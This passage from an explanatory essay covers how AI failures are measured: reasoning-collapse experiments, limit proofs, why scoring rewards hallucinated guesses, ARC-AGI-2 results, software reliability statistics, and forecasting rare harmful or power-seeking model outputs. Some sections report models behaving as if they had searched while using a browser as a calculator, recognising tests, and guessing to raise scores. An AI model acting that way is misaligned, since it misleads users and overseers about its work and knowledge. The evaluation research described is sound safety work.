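Utsho and colleagues expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and took an abrupt collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching. Their own formula for accumulated errors gives reason to doubt this. If each move has a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is 86% with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance falls steeply even if the model's reasoning doesn't change.

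A constant risk per move does not fit all of Apple's data, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If it succeeded 95% of the time, the same risk per move would let it get through the first 40 moves of a longer puzzle 94% of the time. But with eight disks, failures typically came at about move 40, so the risk per move must rise with the size of the puzzle. The design of *LEAD* (2026) could help explain why. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model has to write each move and the resulting position, so a researcher can tell whether the model chose a bad move or misremembered the position.

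The best evidence that newer models still collapse without tools comes from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), which uses a different task. The task has a long hidden rule for labelling rows of bits. Each term of the rule holds when three particular bits are all 1, and a switch in the row turns the term on or off. The label is 1 if an odd number of active terms hold. The model is given the first $g$ terms and 32 labelled rows, and has to find the next term. It can do this by working out what the known terms contribute to each label, removing that contribution, and finding which three of 12 bits explain the rest. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

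| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

This test satisfies the first premise very well, since every puzzle has exactly one answer and a fast procedure for finding it. Two companies' models fail in the same way, which gives some support to the third premise. The second premise does not hold if the models are allowed to run code. About half of the 127 known terms are active in each row, so a model without tools has to check some 2,000 terms by hand, and one mistake can flip a label.

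Having the right program was not enough when the models could not run it. Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with code, then left the program in view but stopped the models from running it. On the next step, both models did no better than guessing, even after three chances to revise.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning inevitably becomes unstable when a model produces it in one uninterrupted stretch of text, and that breaking the work into segments with fresh starts prevents this. If so, the instability is a property of the method and would supply the fourth premise. The million-move solution fits that account. But "inevitably" is a strong word for a conclusion from experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs, so some long outputs cause no trouble.

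The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a limit on how much exact computation these models can do reliably in one stretch of text without running code. That limit matters to a customer who plans to use a model that way. The evidence does not show that language models can't reason, or that a system containing one can't solve the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, and few people could write out 255 correct moves without looking at the disks.

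### What proofs of limits establish

The most cited mathematical proofs of inherent limits are very general and show little about any particular model, so they do little to settle these arguments over prompts and budgets.

According to the *no-free-lunch* theorem, every method of learning from examples has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs if all possible labellings count equally. For example, there are eight ways to label three unlabelled X-ray films "pneumonia" or "clear", and whatever a classifier answers, it gets 1.5 films right on average over the eight. So no method can be best at everything, and each one relies on assumptions about the world. The theorem applies to radiologists too, but both they and the classifier can do better than a coin toss because lungs do not produce all eight labellings equally often.

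*Undecidability* results concern questions that no single procedure can answer correctly in every case. Turing's classic example is whether a given program will ever stop running. No software, including a language model, can be right about every program, so undecidability cannot explain why a model fails where an ordinary program succeeds. It also doesn't rule out a right answer about any particular program; for example, a machine that always answers "yes" is right about the fare program, because that program stops.

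*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a related argument to show that every model must fail on some input. The proof numbers the models and the questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as the opposite of what the model with the same number says, so each model is wrong at least once. The proof is valid, but because it builds the questions from the models' own answers, it doesn't show how often a hospital or a programmer will meet such a question.

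A developer learns more from a more specific proof. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens of output cannot list them all, however well it reasons. As with the shrunken films, the proof shows which property causes the failure, and it is obvious how to remove that property.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes confidently state invented facts, such as a birthday or the title of an article. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces these *hallucinations* partly to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The paper proves that errors are to be expected even if that text contains none.

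Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. From any pretrained model one can build a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. It answers "valid" if the model gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$. Test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements from the training distribution and random errors, and call its error rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?"). The share of false statements that the model generates then satisfies

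$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true share of the text.

If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, which adds to the model's errors. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to false statements because they far outnumber valid ones. The factor 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the classifier's test.

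Suppose a model states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. It always gives the correct date for 800 of them, and for the other 200 it gives all 365 dates the same probability. That probability is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the 200 correct dates. The classifier misjudges 20% of the valid statements and none of the false ones, or 10% overall. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and $\delta$ is zero, so the bound is 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model gives a wrong birthday 19.9% of the time.

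More reasoning would not help this model, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear exactly once in its training text. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear, much as birdwatchers who see many species only once have probably missed others.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about the 200 people. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. If one guesses on the other 30 and gets 3 right, it scores 73, while a model that answers "I don't know" to those 30 scores 70.

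| Scoring rule | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 73 | 70 |
| Each wrong answer costs 3 points | −8 | 70 |

Under the first rule, the model that made 27 false statements ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds 75%.

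Hallucination therefore has one cause in the training method and another in the test. Pretraining leaves the model uncertain about rare facts, and the scoring rewards guessing over answering "I don't know". Changing the scoring would not supply the missing birthdays, but under the current scoring, a model trained to answer "I don't know" when uncertain would rank lower on the leaderboard.

The theorem sets a limit only for well-calibrated models that have been through pretraining alone and always answer. Few customers use such models, and the theorem does not show that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is very badly calibrated, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound does not imply any errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already noted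 that later training reduces hallucinations but makes calibration somewhat worse. A finished product may also look up birthdays.

The argument about scoring is less certain than the inequality, because developers choose their own training rewards and can penalise wrong answers however leaderboards score them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* agrees that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, but it also names rewards for long and confident answers as a cause, and new benchmark rules would not remove those rewards. A penalty also requires someone to choose $t$, which should be higher for a hospital than for a quiz game. The penalty helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

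### Sixteen months of ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest reasoning models of the time, scored 3.0%. Other leading models also scored in the low single digits. People could solve the puzzles, so an observer that spring could have asserted the first premise and, apparently, the third.

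In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high score, but even half that score would refute the claim that models of this kind cannot solve such puzzles. Models from the same year have similar sizes, training data and training techniques, any of which may cause their shared failures. Testing more models in May 2025 would have strengthened the evidence about that year's models but provided little about the next year's.

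Whether Astra uses a different method from o3 depends on what counts as the method. Both are language models that write out reasoning before they answer. If that is the method, o3's failure did not reveal a limit of it. If the method means the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques of early 2025, the failure may have revealed a real limit, which developers overcame by changing those things. OpenAI has published too little about how it built Astra to say which change mattered most. A claim about a limit should state beforehand which changes would count as a new method, so that its defenders cannot simply attribute any later success to a new method.

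The 95.0% score also needs to be checked for construct validity. ARC Prize found strong signs that its older puzzles were well represented in the training data of another company's model. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar grids, its score would show that such models can learn this type of puzzle, but it would be weaker evidence of how they handle unfamiliar types. Both the low score in 2025 and the high one in 2026 need a supporting argument before anyone can draw conclusions from them about general reasoning.

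### Telling a limit from a gap

Each change in the table alters one part of the test or the system and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | If the failures stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unsolvable tasks and correct the answer key | The test caused them | The first premise is safer |
| Allow a longer answer or a shorter format | The budget or format caused them | Find out where the first error occurs |
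| Supply the solution procedure | The model had not found the procedure | The difficulty may lie in carrying it out |
| Ask for one step at a time and take a vote | Errors were building up over a long answer | Single steps may be too hard, or the wrong answers agree |
| Let the model run code | The limit concerns work without tools | The model may not understand the task well enough to program it |
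| Retrain with other random seeds | The first training run was unlucky | Suspect the data, the method or the test |
| Test models with different designs and data | The failure belongs to particular models | A shared limit is more likely, but only for current models |
| Deduct points for wrong answers and retrain | The old scoring encouraged guessing | The model may be unable to tell what it knows |
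| Change only the property that supposedly explains the failure | The explanation gains support, and the limit ends where the property does | Look for another explanation |

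## What observed failures say about unobserved ones

Every change in that table responds to an observed failure, but the second hospital must also consider failures that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the software around the classifier could, very rarely, file a result under the wrong patient. The hospital has processed 10,000 films without this happening and wants to know how rare the error must be.

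### No failures in n tests

Assume that the films are independent random draws from the operational distribution and that each has the same probability $p$ of causing the failure. The chance that $n$ films in a row cause none is then $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

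The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is very close when $p$ is small. If the true rate were above $3/n$, fewer than one in 20 such tests would produce no failures.

The 10,000 clean films therefore support the claim that the software misfiles fewer than 3 results in 10,000. To support a claim of less than one failure per million, the hospital needs about three million clean films, which would take 30 years at 100,000 films a year. If one failure occurs along the way, it needs about 4.7 million films in total. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

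### Reliability that testing cannot show

Some software has to meet much stricter requirements. The usual one for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

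Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate how long the tests would take. If the probability of failure on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once shortens the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years. Supplying inputs faster than they would arrive in use helps only if the system receives them rarely. A tester could get through a million years of inputs fairly quickly if the system handled one a month, but flight control software handles ten or more every second.

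Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't close the gap either. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in a command and control system too. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and each add less to the failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

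Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the versions don't fail independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence at the required level, because observing the joint failures would take too long.

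So something has to be added to the tests. Littlewood and Strigini show how much with a calculation that starts from no prior opinion about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run another million is about 0.1%. Someone who wants to be confident about a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have had good grounds for confidence before the tests began.

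Evidence of reliability could also come from the developers' record, the structure of the design or a mathematical proof, but each has limits. If a development method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, a similar calculation gives 11/12 as the probability that it will succeed again. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining such evidence can justify a claim of higher reliability, but not one as high as one failure in a billion hours.

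They think it more promising to design the whole installation so that it doesn't need such reliable software, for instance by adding simple, separate safety systems. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 tests without a failure by the $3/n$ rule, which is feasible. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, likewise call for designs that suit formal proofs and have few interacting components. Engineers can design a safeguard around a neural network this way, though not the network itself, with its millions of trained parameters.

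Safety standards have not fully resolved the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Counting kinds of failure

When tests do find failures, they also contain information about the kinds they have not found. Suppose 10,000 random tests reveal 40 kinds of failure, 12 of which occurred only once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next test reveals a new kind at

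$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{12}{10{,}000}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, pick one of the 10,000 tests at random and set it aside. It shows a kind of failure that is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 12 tests whose failure occurred once, so the chance of this is exactly 12 in 10,000. The next test is in almost the same position as the one set aside.

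*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many insects in a forest belong to species they have not caught. In the paper's main example, each input corresponds to an insect and each path through the program to a species. A crash counts as a separate species. Böhme ran AFL, a tool that generates inputs by randomly altering sample files, on a library that decodes images.

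| Running time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

AFL's display shows the time since it last found a new path, which is a poor guide to how rare new paths have become. After 12 hours of fuzzing, that time was 18 minutes. After 24 hours it was only 31 seconds, although new paths had become much rarer.

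No input caused a crash. A crash would count as a new species, so Böhme treats the last column as an upper limit on the probability that the next input causes one. If the inputs were independent draws, the $3/n$ rule would give a much lower limit, about one in 40 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for showing how much of the program's behaviour the tests have not reached, and for cases where some failures have already occurred.

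### A falling or a steady rate

Suppose two teams continue testing after the first 10,000 tests and keep counting the kinds of failure they have seen once.

| Random tests | Team A: kinds seen once | Team A: estimate | Team B: kinds seen once | Team B: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 12 in 10,000 | 12 | 12 in 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 4 in 10,000 | 24 | 12 in 10,000 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 12 in 10,000 |

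Team A has probably seen nearly all the kinds of failure that its users will meet at all often. Team B's system has many rare kinds of failure, and 40,000 tests have revealed few of them. Team B has run as many tests as Team A, but its tests are still inadequate as a survey of what can go wrong.

A low estimate is only about frequency. The kinds Team A has not seen may be the most harmful ones, which ISO 21448 would class as unknown hazards. With a million uses a day, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 still means about 100 encounters a day with something the testers never saw. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort failures. If they give every misread film its own category, every failure is new and the rate will hardly fall. (A team that uses the estimate as a stopping rule should also know that it isn't monotonic, since one more test can reveal a new kind and raise it.)

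### When the sample no longer represents use

All these calculations assume random draws from the operational distribution and an unchanged system. Testers often have good reasons to depart from both.

Testers may search for failures instead of sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that a search finds extreme failures but gives no probability, while sampling gives probabilities but can't measure very small ones. AFL also partly searches, since it builds on inputs that reached new paths. Böhme's estimates improved with more testing despite this bias, but they could miss sudden progress. Ten minutes into one run, he forecast that AFL would execute 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark, and it reached 83.3%. His figures also hold only for inputs that AFL can generate, which may differ from the ones users send.

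The inputs may change after the test, as they did when the second hospital installed the classifier. The developers may also retrain the model, and a clean record then strictly applies only to the old version. Even for ordinary programs, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except through another long period without failures.

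Repairs also make the test set unreliable for estimating the failure rate. Suppose the developers repair all 40 kinds of failure perfectly and run the same 10,000 tests again. Nothing fails, and the $3/n$ rule seems to put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. But the repairs do not fix the kinds of failure that never appeared. By the Good-Turing estimate, the developers should expect these to cause about 12 failures in 10,000 fresh tests, four times the supposed limit.

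The $3/n$ rule does not apply here because the developers used these tests to decide what to repair. The old tests can still show whether a repaired failure has returned, but estimating the failure rate requires new tests. A good score on the old tests is even weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the developers retrained the model on the failed examples.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

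A pass-or-fail result discards information when the system's output is partly random. A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once, and a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, use these near misses to forecast what will happen with many more queries than they test. Their method has five steps:

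1. Draw $m$ queries, between 100 and 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries in use.
2. For each query, measure its *elicitation probability* $p$, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. One can sample many outputs and count, or calculate the probability of one particular output directly.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
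4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to $S=1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from the statistics of extremes. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and the researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

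In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is three-quarters here. The forecast is then $10^{-4.5}$ for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400, for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

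Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In a second experiment, they gave a model many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and tested whether it chose actions such as seeking power when answering multiple-choice questions. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

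| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, so the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes very wrong. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

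Most of the forecasts about dangerous substances estimated the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but not quite what developers worry about. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would elicit the keyword more than half the time.

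The method supports stronger conclusions from a small test than the $3/n$ rule because it assumes a particular shape for the tail. This assumption serves as the prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini required. The experiments support it only for forecasts covering at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while companies handle billions. The test queries also came from the same distribution as the later ones, so the results don't show how well the method works when users adapt their attacks.

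*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for a case where extending the line must fail. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of cases behaves quite differently from the rest. The probability that none of them appears among $m$ tests but at least one appears among $N$ uses is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big]$$

If one case in 100,000 is of this kind, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 tests will include none of them and a million uses will include at least one. The ten highest test scores would then contain no evidence of the cases that matter most.

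Other work tries to measure small probabilities instead of extrapolating to them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then samples from that version. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model gives it once in a million, each harmful answer from the unsafe version counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. This *importance sampling* needs far fewer samples, but it estimates the risk for a given query, so someone still has to know which queries users will send. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes better ways to score estimates of probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

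### Forecasts checked against use

Few developers have published both forecasts of a model's behaviour and what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did so for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, they contain few of the signs that models use to recognise a test.

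The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although they had improved the method after the release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. One would expect this result if searching for failures gives little information about how often they occur.

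The simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 that changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors remained when GPT-5.4's own conversations were replayed with GPT-5.4, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these releases, these differences distorted the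 forecasts more than the change in what users asked did, though a model with quite new abilities might attract different requests.

Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. A search through about 700,000 replies by GPT-5.4 after its release found none. They conclude that no new kind occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. The $3/n$ rule would have given a limit of once in 233,000, but it assumes that testers recognise a failure the first time they see it. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their search would find a kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Even this assumption is hard to verify. The evidence for it is that the search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that behaviour was fairly common.

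A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for this. That would not help with failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because users of the old model had no reason to write the messages that would trigger them.
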